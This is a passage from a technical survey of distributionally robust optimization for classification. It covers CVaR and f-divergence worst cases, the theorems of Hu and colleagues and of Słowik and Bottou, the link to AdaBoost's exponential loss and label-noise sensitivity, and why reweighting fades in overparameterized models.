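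In 2021, Zhai and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS, CelebA, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. For small $\alpha$, its test CVaR was far below that of a single ordinary model on all four datasets. For large $\alpha$, it matched the ordinary model because the linear program put almost all the probability on the first model in the series. The method did not lower the average error, and it improved CVaR by lowering accuracy on the majority. The comparison also used the expected zero-one loss, on which randomization has a built-in advantage. Zhai and colleagues point out that the model with the lowest CVaR need not have the best worst-group accuracy.

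Whether this helps the person who receives the prediction depends on how often they use the system. Someone who dictates messages all day is better off with a speech recognizer that fails on a fifth of their sentences than with one that fails on all of them. But someone who applies once for a loan gets a single answer, which is either right or wrong. Two identical applicants may also get different answers, and the rejected one could reasonably call that arbitrary.

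The CVaR of 0.2 assumes that the adversary chooses its weights before the random draw. About 10% of the predictions people actually receive are wrong, so if the adversary chooses after the draw, the CVaR is 1 again. Randomization spreads the risk of a mistake across more people but doesn't change the number of mistakes.

People can also game random answers. In an example from Zhai and colleagues, a credit-card applicant reapplies until approved. If 80% of the models would reject the applicant and each application draws a new model, at least one of five applications succeeds with probability 67%. Fixing the draw for each applicant would prevent this, but an applicant with an unlucky draw would then be rejected every time.

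### When the error rate is not the goal

Duchi and Namkoong developed their theory for a general loss and took good performance on hard examples, measured by that loss, as the goal. For the chi-square divergence they show that the worst-case risk equals

$$\min_\eta\;\left\{\eta+\sqrt{1+\delta}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^2\big]}\right\},$$

where $(\ell-\eta)_+$ is the amount by which the loss exceeds the threshold $\eta$, or zero if it does not. Losses below the threshold do not count, and those above it count by their square. Minimizing the worst case is therefore the same as controlling the upper tail of the losses. The theorem does not apply to this goal when the loss is continuous.

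This view is natural in regression, where engineers usually train and test with the same loss, as Hu and colleagues point out. It also makes sense for a classifier whose probabilities feed into a decision. A doctor who orders a scan whenever the risk of a disease exceeds 5% needs to distinguish a 1% risk from a 20% risk, though a classifier with a 50% cutoff would call both patients healthy.

Duchi and Namkoong report that their robust models had lower losses on hard cases but somewhat worse average performance. They also note that the worst-case objective need not beat ordinary training under a shift other than the worst one. Robust training can also need more data. If $f(t)$ grows like $t^k$, the excess worst-case risk shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ for $k\ge2$ but more slowly for smaller $k$, and they prove that no method can do much better. At $k=1.5$ the rate is $n^{-1/3}$, so halving the error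 takes eight times as much data instead of four.

A useless model can also have a low tail loss. In the appendix to the 2018 experiments, unstructured DRO with the Kullback-Leibler divergence cut the worst-case cross-entropy on "adult" from 1.28 to 0.69, as intended. But 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2, the loss of a model that gives both classes a probability of one half on every input. Such a model has the same loss everywhere, so the adversary gains nothing by reweighting.

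On four of the two-class tasks, the average and worst-case cross-entropy of unstructured DRO were both 0.69, which means that its predicted probabilities were close to one half for nearly every example. On "adult", its average cross-entropy was 0.65, about twice the 0.33 of ordinary training. A prediction can still be correct when the probability of the right class is only slightly above one half, and the error rate on "adult" barely changed. But the probabilities, which were the reason for using a continuous loss, had lost most of their information.

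The trade-off between worst-case and average loss was less extreme with chi-square at the same radius. On "adult", the worst-case cross-entropy fell from 0.69 to 0.61 while the average rose from 0.33 to 0.41. Optimizing for the tail can therefore be sensible, but practitioners who do this should check whether the model's forecasts still vary across inputs.

### Robust training as ordinary training on other data

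With a smooth loss, robust training has a different relationship to ordinary training. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, proved that any solution of a DRO problem over a finite set of distributions is also a stationary point of ordinary training on some mixture of them. (A stationary point is one where the gradient is zero.)

Suppose that no mixture of the distributions has a zero gradient at a robust solution. Then a small step in some direction lowers the loss on every distribution. That step also lowers the worst-case loss, so the point was not a solution. The result extends to infinite sets of distributions under a mild condition, which reweightings of a finite training set always satisfy. A robust solution is therefore a stationary point of ordinary training on a reweighted version of the same data.

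This does not conflict with the theorem by Hu and colleagues, in which robust training leads back to the original, unweighted data, because the two results cover different losses. Słowik and Bottou need differentiable losses, whereas Hu and colleagues consider the zero-one loss. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so a statement about stationary points would be uninformative.

The converse needs an adjustment called calibration, which subtracts a constant $r_P$ from the loss on each distribution $P$ before taking the maximum:

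$$\min_\theta\max_{P}\;\big(R_P(\theta)-r_P\big)$$

Any local minimum of ordinary training on a mixture is a local minimum of this problem if each $r_P$ equals the loss on $P$ at that point. For convex losses, the two kinds of training are then equivalent. Hanselle and colleagues state this equivalence without the convexity condition, but for neural networks a local minimum of this problem may not be a local minimum of ordinary training. Słowik and Bottou construct two loss curves whose maximum is lowest at a point where their average has a local peak, so ordinary training on the average would move away from that point. They expect such cases to be rare in large networks but say a firm conclusion would need more evidence.

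Their example is a linear classifier for a majority and a minority that need different decision boundaries. Ordinary training got 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority right, and DRO over the two groups got 83% and 82%. An earlier version of the work, *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (Słowik and Bottou, 2021), describes this as a rise in average accuracy from 77.5% to 82.5%. Those averages weight both groups equally. If the majority makes up more than 63% of the population, DRO lowers overall accuracy.

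The calibration constants $r_P$ determine what counts as fair treatment of a difficult group. Suppose one camera takes blurry pictures on which no model can get the loss below 0.6, while a loss of 0.1 is attainable on the sharp pictures. Without calibration, the objective gives no reason to keep the loss on sharp pictures below 0.6. Słowik and Bottou recommend first training a model on each group alone and using the best performance it reaches as that group's constant. If that performance is unacceptable for some group, DRO cannot fix it, and the engineers need better data or a better model for that group.

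They conclude that with DRO, the hard decision becomes which distributions and constants to choose. No single reweighted dataset is right for every purpose, because the weights depend on the loss, the model and those choices.

### Two readings of the theorem

The result by Hu and colleagues can be read to mean that DRO is useless for classification, and some experiments fit this reading. In the table above, unstructured DRO never had a lower error than ordinary training. *Contextures* (2025), a work on representation learning theory, calls reweighting and DRO heuristic. It cites a large empirical study in which reweighting did no better than ordinary training on most real datasets, and whose researchers argued that earlier reports of gains came from poorly tuned baselines.

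The theorem does not imply that robust training is useless in general, since robust training in practice minimizes a smooth loss. CVaR training did improve worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and group weights lowered the structured worst case on nearly every task in the table. In 2026, Hanselle and colleagues compared many robust methods on images and on reward modeling, where a model learns to predict which answers people prefer. The best method depended on the task, the measure of success and the validation data, and well-chosen combinations often beat the best single method. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that robust training is useless, although most of the methods compared do not use an f-divergence.

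The other reading, which the previous section applied to corrupted labels, is that ordinary classification is already optimal against unrestricted reweighting. This reading is more accurate, and the "satimage" results with classes as groups illustrate it. Ordinary classification had an error of 25.2%, and the method designed to protect against the worst case had an error of 30.8%. By the closed form for Kullback-Leibler, the worst-case errors at the radius used there are about 73% for ordinary classification and about 79% for the robust method.

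An engineer who cares about mistakes and fears every possible reweighting should therefore lower the ordinary error, for example with more data or a better model. But most people have some idea of which shifts are likely. The optimality of ordinary training shouldn't reassure them, because a classifier like A can be optimal in this sense and still fail an entire group.

The second reading also helps explain gains like the one on Waterbirds. CVaR training and ordinary training had the same worst-case error there, so the improvement must have come from how cross-entropy distributes the adversary's weight among the examples, which the theorem does not cover.

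## How training losses push the worst case onto mislabeled points

The zero-one loss is the same for every mistake, but cross-entropy is larger for some mistakes than others, so the adversary can give the most weight to those with the largest losses. These are often mislabeled examples, because a good classifier is confident in the true label and therefore has a very large loss on the wrong one.

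### A hundred training points

Consider a two-class task with 100 training examples. One is mislabeled and has a loss of 6, so the model gives its recorded label a probability of 0.25%. Nine come from a minority that the model handles badly. Each has a loss of 1, so the model gives the correct label a probability of 37% and misclassifies the example. The other 90 are easy and have a loss of 0.05 each.

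With the zero-one loss, a Kullback-Leibler or chi-square adversary would weight the ten mistakes equally, so the mislabeled point could receive at most 10% of the total weight. With cross-entropy, it can receive far more.

| Objective | Weight on the mislabeled point | Weight on the nine minority points | Weight on the 90 easy points | Mislabeled point's share of the pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1% | 9% | 90% | 9% |
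| CVaR, $\alpha=0.05$ | 20% | 80% | 0% | 28% |
| Chi-square, $\delta=19$ | 40% | 58% | 2% | 52% |
| Kullback-Leibler, $\lambda=1$ | 77% | 5% | 18% | 95% |

The three robust objectives protect groups down to nearly the same size. A Kullback-Leibler ball contains every group with share $m$ once its radius reaches $\log(1/m)$. A temperature (the multiplier on the divergence) of $\lambda=1$ corresponds here to a radius of 3.03, which covers groups down to 4.8% of the data. The other two sets cover groups down to 5%.

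The last column measures how strongly the mislabeled point pulls on the model's scores. An example's pull is its weight times the slope of its loss, and cross-entropy is steep where the model is badly wrong and nearly flat where it is right. The mislabeled point therefore has 9% of the total pull even in ordinary training, and nearly all of it under the Kullback-Leibler weights.

CVaR limits the damage by capping each weight at 20, and most of the weight goes to the minority. The Kullback-Leibler adversary gives the minority 5% of the weight, less than the 9% it has in ordinary training, even though protecting minorities is a main reason for using the method.

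A smaller radius helps. At 0.5, which Hu and colleagues used in their experiments, the temperature in this example would be 1.76, and the mislabeled point would get 22% of the weight and the minority 11%. Discarding the highest loss before reweighting, which a later section examines, would also help here. Zhai and colleagues investigated how often real data behave like this by removing examples and flipping labels, as a later section describes.

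The table shows the weights at one moment in training. Training then changes the model to lower the mislabeled point's loss, raising the loss on other points, until the weighted gradients balance. Whether this changes any predictions depends on how flexible the model is.

### With unlimited flexibility, the decisions stay the same

The Bayes optimal classifier predicts the most probable label for every input, which gives it the lowest possible error rate on the data distribution. Hu and colleagues showed that robust training still yields this classifier even with a smooth loss, if the model is flexible enough. Their result (Theorem 2) relies on a property called calibration.

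For two classes, give the labels the values $+1$ and $-1$ and let the model output a score whose sign is its prediction. The margin is the label times the score, so it is negative when the model is wrong. Let $\phi$ be the loss as a function of the margin, and let $\eta$ be the probability of the positive label at some input. The expected loss of a score $\alpha$ there is

$$C_\eta(\alpha)=\eta\,\phi(\alpha)+(1-\eta)\,\phi(-\alpha).$$

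Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, call a loss classification-calibrated if, for every $\eta$ other than one half, a score with the wrong sign always costs more than the best score:

$$\inf_{\alpha:\,\alpha(2\eta-1)\le 0} C_\eta(\alpha)\;>\;\inf_{\alpha} C_\eta(\alpha).$$

The exponential loss $\phi(m)=e^{-m}$ is calibrated. For example, if 70% of the labels at an input are positive, a score of 0.42 minimizes the expected loss at 0.92, while any score of zero or below gives an expected loss of at least 1. The logistic loss (two-class cross-entropy) and the hinge loss of support vector machines are also calibrated.

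Theorem 2 makes the following assumptions:

- The learner knows the true training distribution.
- The model can represent any function (strictly, any measurable one).
- The divergence has a differentiable $f$, which excludes CVaR.
- The loss is calibrated and treats the classes symmetrically.

Under these assumptions, every robust solution makes the Bayes optimal prediction wherever the adversary's worst-case distribution has nonzero probability, and at least one solution does so everywhere. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the adversary always gives every example some weight, so every solution makes the Bayes optimal prediction everywhere.

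The proof is by contradiction. Suppose 70% of the photographs that look a certain way show waterbirds, but the robust classifier predicts "landbird" for them. Because the loss is calibrated, this prediction is optimal only if the adversary's weights make landbirds the more common label there. Landbirds are 30% of these photographs, so each landbird photograph must have more weight than each waterbird photograph. But the classifier is right about the landbirds and wrong about the waterbirds, so the adversary could raise the loss by moving some weight to the waterbirds. This would bring the weights closer together, which cannot increase the divergence, so the original weights were not the worst case.

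This argument overlooks ties. Take a single input with 70% positive labels and a Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.1. The adversary can now make the two labels equally common, and with the logistic loss the learner's best response is a score of exactly zero, which favors neither label. If a share $e$ of the labels is wrong at every input, a radius of

$$-\tfrac12\log\big(4e(1-e)\big)$$

is enough to produce such a tie everywhere. At a radius of 0.5, this happens once about 10% of the labels are wrong. It may explain why the Kullback-Leibler models in the 2018 experiments gave probabilities close to one half on four two-class tasks.

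The assumptions are strong, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. In practice, the learner has a finite sample in which most inputs appear once, so a fully flexible model can reproduce every recorded label, including the wrong ones. The next section covers that case. A linear or heavily regularized model cannot adjust its prediction at one input without changing others, so a mislabeled point with 77% of the weight can worsen the predictions for correctly labeled points.

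### Robust training as ordinary training with a steeper loss

Hu and colleagues also proved a result for finite samples and limited models, Theorem 3 in their paper. It applies to any model with a single real-valued output, including linear models and neural networks for two-class problems. They call one loss steeper than another if its slope equals the other's slope multiplied by a factor that rises with the loss:

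$$\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{steep}}}{\partial \hat y}=h(\ell)\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat y}.$$

Here $\hat y$ is the model's output and $h$ is a non-negative function that never decreases and is not constant. By the theorem, any stationary point of robust training with loss $\ell$ is also a stationary point of ordinary training with some steeper loss, on the same data with equal weights. The derivation has three steps.

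1. At a stationary point, the weighted gradients sum to zero. The weights depend on the parameters as well, but because the adversary has already chosen the worst ones, a small change in the weights has no first-order effect on the risk (Danskin's theorem).
2. The weights never decrease as the loss rises. If an example with a lower loss had a higher weight than another, the adversary could swap the two weights. The divergence would stay the same and the risk would go up, so the original weights were not optimal. Examples with equal losses can share their weight equally. The weight of an example is therefore a non-decreasing function $r^*(\ell)$ of its loss.
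3. Define a new loss whose slope is $r^*(\ell)$ times the slope of $\ell$. The weighted sum in the first step is now the gradient of the new loss's plain average, so that gradient is zero too.

Słowik and Bottou describe the same stationary point as the original loss on reweighted data. Hu and colleagues move the weights into the loss.

The new loss depends on the robust solution, so it generally can't be written down before training and minimized instead. If the original loss is convex in the model's output and the model is linear in its parameters, both problems are convex, so the robust solution is also a global minimum of the new problem.

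For two-class problems, Hu and colleagues show that the steeper loss of a convex, calibrated loss is also convex and calibrated, provided that the adversary gives positive weight to a point with a score of zero. This condition always holds for Kullback-Leibler weights but can fail for CVaR. In the 100-point example, the CVaR adversary gives no weight to any loss below 1, and the logistic loss at a score of zero is 0.69, so the new loss is flat there. A classifier that gave every recorded label a probability of 40% would get every label wrong, yet the new loss would be flat at all of its predictions.

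Hu and colleagues conclude from the theorem that robust training, like ordinary training, aims for the classifier that is optimal on the training distribution. They think the steeper loss does more harm than good in classification because it makes the classifier sensitive to outliers without making its error rate robust.

The outlier sensitivity follows from the steeper slope. The conclusion about robustness is less well supported, because calibration guarantees the right decisions only for unrestricted models. With a limited model, two calibrated losses can produce different decision boundaries, and one may be more accurate on a minority group. This may explain the gain from CVaR training on Waterbirds.

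### The exponential loss of AdaBoost

The steeper loss has a simple form for the logistic loss with Kullback-Leibler weights at a temperature of 1. With margin $m$, the logistic loss and its slope are

$$\ell=\log(1+e^{-m}),\qquad \frac{d\ell}{dm}=-\frac{e^{-m}}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

The adversary's weight is proportional to $e^{\ell}=1+e^{-m}$. Multiplying it by the slope cancels the denominator and leaves $-e^{-m}$, which is the slope of

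$$\ell_{\text{steep}}=1+e^{-m}.$$

Apart from the constant, this is the exponential loss used by the boosting algorithm AdaBoost. The slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1 in magnitude, whereas that of the exponential loss reaches 148 at a margin of $-5$. Among the 100 examples, the mislabeled point has a slope of 402, and the other 99 points have a combined slope of 20.

In this case the match does not depend on the solution. *Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure* (2026) uses a version of Kullback-Leibler DRO that fixes the temperature and charges the adversary $\lambda$ times the divergence, instead of limiting the divergence to a radius. For classification, the worst-case value is then

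$$\lambda\log\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e^{\ell_i/\lambda}\right).$$

The logarithm is increasing, so minimizing this objective is the same as minimizing the average of $e^{\ell_i/\lambda}$. With the logistic loss, that is the average of $(1+e^{-m_i})^{1/\lambda}$. At $\lambda=1$ it is AdaBoost's loss plus a constant. Lowering the temperature $\lambda$ makes the loss even steeper, and as the temperature rises, the solution approaches that of ordinary logistic regression.

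The same formula shows Theorem 2 at work. For a model with unlimited flexibility, one can minimize the expected loss separately at each input, and the best score is

$$\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

Ordinary logistic training would give the logarithm without the factor in front. The factor is positive, so robust training never changes the sign of the score, but it makes the model less confident. If 1% of the labels at an input are wrong, ordinary training gives the correct label a probability of 99%, and robust training at $\lambda=1$ gives it 91%.

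Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, list the boosting algorithm AdaBoost among the well-known methods that DRO can reproduce. *A Distributionally Robust Boosting Algorithm* (2019) generalizes AdaBoost by alternating between finding the worst-case weights and updating the predictor, which allows other divergences to replace Kullback-Leibler.

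Exponential weights remain popular. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) presents their emphasis on high-loss examples as a benefit, and *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a Kullback-Leibler set to train language models on human preferences. The argument for these weights, that a model most needs to improve on high-loss examples, holds only if those examples are labeled correctly.

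### Label noise and AdaBoost

Boosting researchers found early on that AdaBoost, which uses the exponential loss, is sensitive to randomly flipped labels. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) already describes this sensitivity as well documented. For robust training, the most useful comparison is between AdaBoost and LogitBoost, which uses the logistic loss. This amounts to comparing Kullback-Leibler DRO at $\lambda=1$ with ordinary training, although boosting algorithms may stop before they reach the minimum of their loss.

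Yoav Freund, one of AdaBoost's inventors, ran this comparison on synthetic data in *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009). Each example had 20 random numbers between 0 and 1, and its label depended on whether the first five added up to at least 2.5. Freund flipped some of the training labels, then built classifiers by combining simple rules that each tested one of the 20 numbers. He trained on 2,000 examples, repeated the experiment 15 times, and measured errors against the uncorrupted labels.

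| Flipped labels | Error of AdaBoost | Error of LogitBoost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.5% | 7.1% |
| 20% | 15.6% | 11.2% |

The steeper loss raised the error by more than four percentage points at both noise levels. Freund's algorithm, which stops fitting points far on the wrong side of the boundary, had errors of 4.3% and 6.5%, so the noise also increased the error with the logistic loss.

His other test was much harder for both losses. Each example has 21 features with the value $+1$ or $-1$, and a majority vote over the features always gives the right label. In a quarter of the examples, all 21 features agree with the label. In the rest, only 11 do, so the vote is right by a margin of 1. Flipping the label of a unanimous example gives it a margin of $-21$ under the correct rule. Moving away from the correct rule to make that margin less negative can lower a convex loss a lot, even if many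 examples with a margin of 1 end up on the wrong side. With 10% of the labels flipped, AdaBoost's error on the clean labels was 24.3% and LogitBoost's was 22.6%.

This test comes from Long and Servedio (*Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters*, 2010). They proved that for any boosting method based on a convex loss of this general type, and any nonzero rate of random label noise, there is a dataset that the method learns easily without the noise but classifies no better than a coin flip once the noise is added. On such data, replacing the exponential loss with the logistic loss is not enough to prevent this failure.

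*What killed the Convex Booster?* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2022) attributes this failure to linear models, although many readers had taken it to mean that convex losses cannot cope with noisy labels. The paper reproduces the failure with a wider range of losses, then presents a boosting algorithm that can also build decision trees and other partitions of the data. On Long and Servedio's data, the algorithm fails with linear models but learns the Bayes optimal predictions at any noise level with these other models.

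Their result agrees with Theorem 2. If a model can set its prediction separately for each region, a few wrong labels in a region only lower its confidence there, and the majority label still determines the prediction. A linear model uses the same parameters everywhere, so a mislabeled point in one region can flip predictions in another. But Mansour and colleagues assume that the learner sees the whole domain, so their analysis does not address how well a flexible model trained on a finite noisy sample would do on new inputs.

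### How fast the worst case grows

The examples so far compare weights for particular radii. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2020), in *Worst-Case Sensitivity*, offer a more general measure. They ask how fast the worst-case value rises when the radius grows from zero, and call this rate the worst-case sensitivity. If $V(\varepsilon)$ is the worst-case value at radius $\varepsilon$, the sensitivity is

$$S=\lim_{\varepsilon\downarrow0}\frac{V(\varepsilon)-V(0)}{\varepsilon}.$$

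For smooth f-divergences, such as Kullback-Leibler and chi-square, the value rises with the square root of the radius, so the denominator becomes $\sqrt\varepsilon$. The sensitivity is then

$$S=\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}{f''(1)}}.$$

With the chi-square convention used here, $f''(1)=2$ and the sensitivity is the standard deviation of the loss. Robust training with a small radius therefore trades the average loss against its spread. Gotoh and colleagues also derived formulas for other sets, each with a different measure of spread. The table shows four of these measures for the 100 points, before and after correcting the mislabeled point's label, which lowers its loss to 0.05.

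| Set of distributions | Sensitivity | With the wrong label | With the corrected label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | Standard deviation of the loss | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| Total variation, $f(t)=\lvert t-1\rvert$ | Half the range of the loss | 2.98 | 0.48 |
| Weights capped at $1+\varepsilon$ | Mean minus minimum | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| $(1-\varepsilon)$ mean $+\;\varepsilon$ CVaR, $\alpha=0.05$ | CVaR minus mean | 1.81 | 0.86 |

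The rows use different units of radius, so numbers can be compared only within a row. One wrong label more than doubles the chi-square sensitivity and accounts for 82% of the variance. With total variation, the sensitivity depends only on the highest and lowest losses, and the wrong label makes it about six times as large. For the zero-one loss, the chi-square sensitivity would be 0.30 with the wrong label and 0.29 with the right one.

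The capped weights behave differently because a cap barely above 1 only lets the adversary take weight from the easiest examples and spread it thinly over all the others. The sensitivity therefore depends on the lowest losses. Gotoh and colleagues warn that controlling the spread of these low losses may lengthen the high-loss tail, so a solution that is robust for one uncertainty set can be less robust than the ordinary solution for another. CVaR at $\alpha=0.05$ has a cap of 20, far above this range.

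When the radius is close to zero, all smooth divergences behave alike after rescaling the radius, because the adversary raises each weight in proportion to how far the loss is above the mean. The choice of divergence matters at larger radii. For the 100 points, a Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.5 and a chi-square radius of 1 have the same small-radius approximation, but the mislabeled point gets 22% of the weight with Kullback-Leibler and 10% with chi-square.

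### Why regression is different

Regression usually uses the same loss for training and testing, so lowering its worst case directly improves the measure engineers care about. Theorem 3 also applies to regression with a single output, where Hu and colleagues accept that a steeper loss can make a model robust but add that it can also make learning extremely sensitive to outliers. They advise practitioners to make sure the data contain no outliers.

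Suppose someone has ten measurements, nine equal to 10 and one equal to 20, and wants to predict future ones with a single number that gives a small squared error. Ordinary training returns the mean, 11. With CVaR at $\alpha=0.2$, the adversary can put half the weight on the measurement of 20, which moves the robust prediction to 15.

| What the 20 turns out to be | Squared error of 11 | Squared error of 15 |
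|---|---|---|
| A real value that makes up half of future measurements | 41 | 25 |
| A typing error for 10 | 1 | 25 |

The robust prediction is much better if the population shifts but much worse if the value was a mistake. In classification, mistakes in the data still do harm, but the benefit under a shift is less certain because a lower worst-case cross-entropy need not mean fewer classification errors.

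Robust statistics has long dealt with the second situation, in which errors corrupt the data before anyone fits a model. Blanchet and colleagues contrast it with DRO, which prepares for later changes. They describe robust statistics as closer to minimizing the loss under the most favorable distribution near the data, rather than the worst, in the hope of undoing the corruption.

*Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) applies this reversal to classification. It keeps the f-divergence ball but chooses the weights that minimize the loss, so high-loss examples lose weight on the assumption that their labels are probably wrong. Examples from a neglected minority would lose weight in the same way. Handling both corrupted training data and a later distribution shift requires combining the two approaches. *Distributionally Robust Optimization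 with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) formulates this combined problem and gives an efficient algorithm with proven error bounds.

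## Models that can fit every training example

A model with more parameters than training examples can often fit all of them, including the mislabeled ones, and drive every loss to zero. The weighted average loss is then zero whatever weights the adversary chooses, so the model minimizes both the average loss and the worst-case risk. The zero-one equivalence relied on the loss having only two values, but this argument also covers the smooth losses used in training.

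A robust model and an ordinary one can both reach zero training loss and still differ. A model with spare parameters can usually fit the data in infinitely many ways, and the resulting models can differ greatly on new examples from a minority group. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved that under certain conditions gradient descent reaches the same solution with or without reweighting. They wanted to explain experiments, such as Byrd and Lipton's in 2019, in which the effect of example weights faded as training went on.

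### Why the weights drop out

Generalized reweighting, as Zhai and colleagues define it, covers every method that assigns weights to the examples at each training step $t$ and then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\gamma\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N r_{i,t}\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta_t)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the learning rate, and the weights $r_{i,t}$ average 1. In ordinary training they are always 1. They can also stay fixed at other values, as in importance weighting, which typically gives every group the same total weight, or depend on the losses, as in DRO.

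For a linear model with squared loss, the gradient on an example is its input vector times the prediction error, so each step adds some multiple of each training input to the parameters. Reweighting the examples changes these multiples, but the total change to the parameters is still a combination of the inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits all the targets, so every reweighting method whose training loss goes to zero converges to that solution.

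A linear model with three parameters, all starting at zero, is trained by gradient descent on two examples with inputs $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$ and targets $1$ and $-1$. After any number of steps, the parameters have the form $(a,\,b,\,a+b)$. Fitting both examples requires $2a+b=1$ and $a+2b=-1$, so $a=1$, $b=-1$ and the parameters are $(1,-1,0)$. The parameters $(0,-2,1)$ also fit both examples, but gradient descent from zero cannot reach them. Giving the second example a hundred times the weight of the first changes the path of gradient descent, but it still ends at $(1,-1,0)$.

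Zhai and colleagues also proved that the loss goes to zero if the learning rate is small enough and each weight converges to a positive value. They tested this on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, with a linear model of 784 parameters. Ordinary training, importance weighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. Group DRO multiplies a group's weight by an exponential of its loss at every step, so its weights stop changing once the losses vanish.

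The weights have to stay positive because a permanent weight of zero is the same as deleting the example, as Runtian Zhai explains in *Contextures*. Without the second example, the toy model above would end at $(0.5,\,0,\,0.5)$ and predict $0.5$ for the second input instead of $-1$. Trimming can therefore change the final model in a way that upweighting cannot, if it keeps excluding the same examples.

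### Classification losses

Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero. Once a linear classifier gets every training example right, it can always lower the loss further by scaling up its parameters, so they grow without limit and only their direction settles. Zhai and colleagues proved that, for linearly independent inputs and weights that settle at positive values, this direction is the max-margin classifier:

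$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_{\|\theta\|=1}\;\min_i\; y_i\langle\theta,x_i\rangle$$

It maximizes the margin of the training example closest to the boundary, and the weights do not appear in it.

At a large margin $m$, the logistic loss is about $e^{-m}$, and a weight of $w$ turns this into $w e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\log w)}$. Multiplying an example's weight by 10 therefore has the same effect as reducing its margin by 2.3. This fixed shift matters less as the margins grow, but it takes a long time to become negligible. It falls to a tenth of the margin only when the margin reaches 23, where the loss is about $10^{-10}$.

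CVaR does not strictly meet the conditions of this theorem, because it gives most examples a weight of zero at any moment. A simple bound suggests that it makes no difference. The worst-case risk is never below the average loss and never above the largest loss, which is at most $N$ times the average. Replacing the average with any f-divergence worst case therefore changes the objective by a factor of at most $N$, equivalent to a margin shift of at most about $\log N$. Among models whose parameters have a given length, the one with the lowest worst-case risk must approach the max-margin classifier as that length grows. (This concerns the minimizers, and does not prove that gradient descent follows them.)

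If a loss has a heavier tail and falls like $1/m$, a weight of 10 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 10, however large the margin is. In *Contextures*, Zhai found that on the six digit images, the directions from reweighting and ordinary training ended about 0.06 apart with the logistic loss, while with a polynomial tail the gap was above 0.22 and still growing. When the weights affect the result, it matters again whether they are on the right examples.

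### Wide networks and regularization

The linear argument extends to very wide neural networks. With suitable scaling, each parameter moves so little during training that the network behaves like a linear model whose inputs are the gradients of its output at the starting parameters. Zhai and colleagues proved that, for squared loss, a reweighted network and an ordinary one that start from the same parameters end up with nearly the same output on every test input in a bounded region. Their bound on the gap shrinks with the fourth root of the width, so halving the bound takes a network sixteen times as wide.

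The proof does not carry over to unregularized cross-entropy, the most common case in practice, because the parameters grow without limit and the linear approximation breaks down. A penalty on the distance from the starting point keeps the parameters finite, which let Zhai and colleagues prove a result for both losses.

Such a penalty does make the solution depend on the weights. When two training inputs are perpendicular and have length 1, a linear model starting from zero predicts the fraction $q/(q+\mu)$ of each example's target, where $q$ is that example's share of the total weight and $\mu$ is the strength of the penalty.

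| Penalty $\mu$ | Fit with 90% of the weight | Fit with 10% of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 50% |

With the weak penalty, the model fits both examples almost fully, and swapping their weights would hardly change it. The weights matter a lot with the strong penalty, but the model then no longer fits its training data.

That trade-off also holds for wide networks. If the regularized network's training loss falls below $\varepsilon$ under squared loss, its predictions differ from those of the unregularized ordinary network by on the order of $\sqrt\varepsilon$. In the experiment on six digits, all three methods still reached the same parameters with a penalty of 0.1. With a penalty of 10, they reached different parameters and the training loss stayed above zero.

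The guarantee for cross-entropy is weaker. It ensures only that the regularized network makes the same decision as the max-margin model where that model's output exceeds a threshold proportional to $1/\sqrt{-\log 2\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the training loss. Cutting the loss from 0.01 to 0.000001 lowers this threshold by only 45%, so the two models could still disagree near the decision boundary.

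### Where real training departs from the theory

The theorems cover linear models and extremely wide networks after unlimited training. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge both restrictions, and note that ordinary networks may not behave like their linear approximations. They accept that early stopping lets reweighting beat ordinary training on some easy tasks, but cite the large comparison of methods mentioned earlier, and another from 2021, in which early stopping brought no significant gain on real applications.

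The linear approximation may not be essential. *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (Wang, 2026) studies networks with one hidden layer whose parameters can all move substantially during training. The networks learn which of two treatments suits a patient, using a logistic loss weighted by each patient's outcome. In the limit of infinite width and training time, if the rescaled predictions converge, they converge to the simplest function that separates the training data, as measured by the total size of the network's weights. This criterion does not include the outcome weights. However, the result applies to fixed outcome weights, and an adversary's weights change during training.

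The assumption of unlimited training is harder to defend. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, note that even linear models approach the max-margin solution exponentially slowly. They trained a small network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. With ordinary training, the network could tell the two large classes apart by step 40, but not the two small ones until step 183. With class weights inversely proportional to class size, it learned the distinctions more evenly, with balanced gains by step 70.

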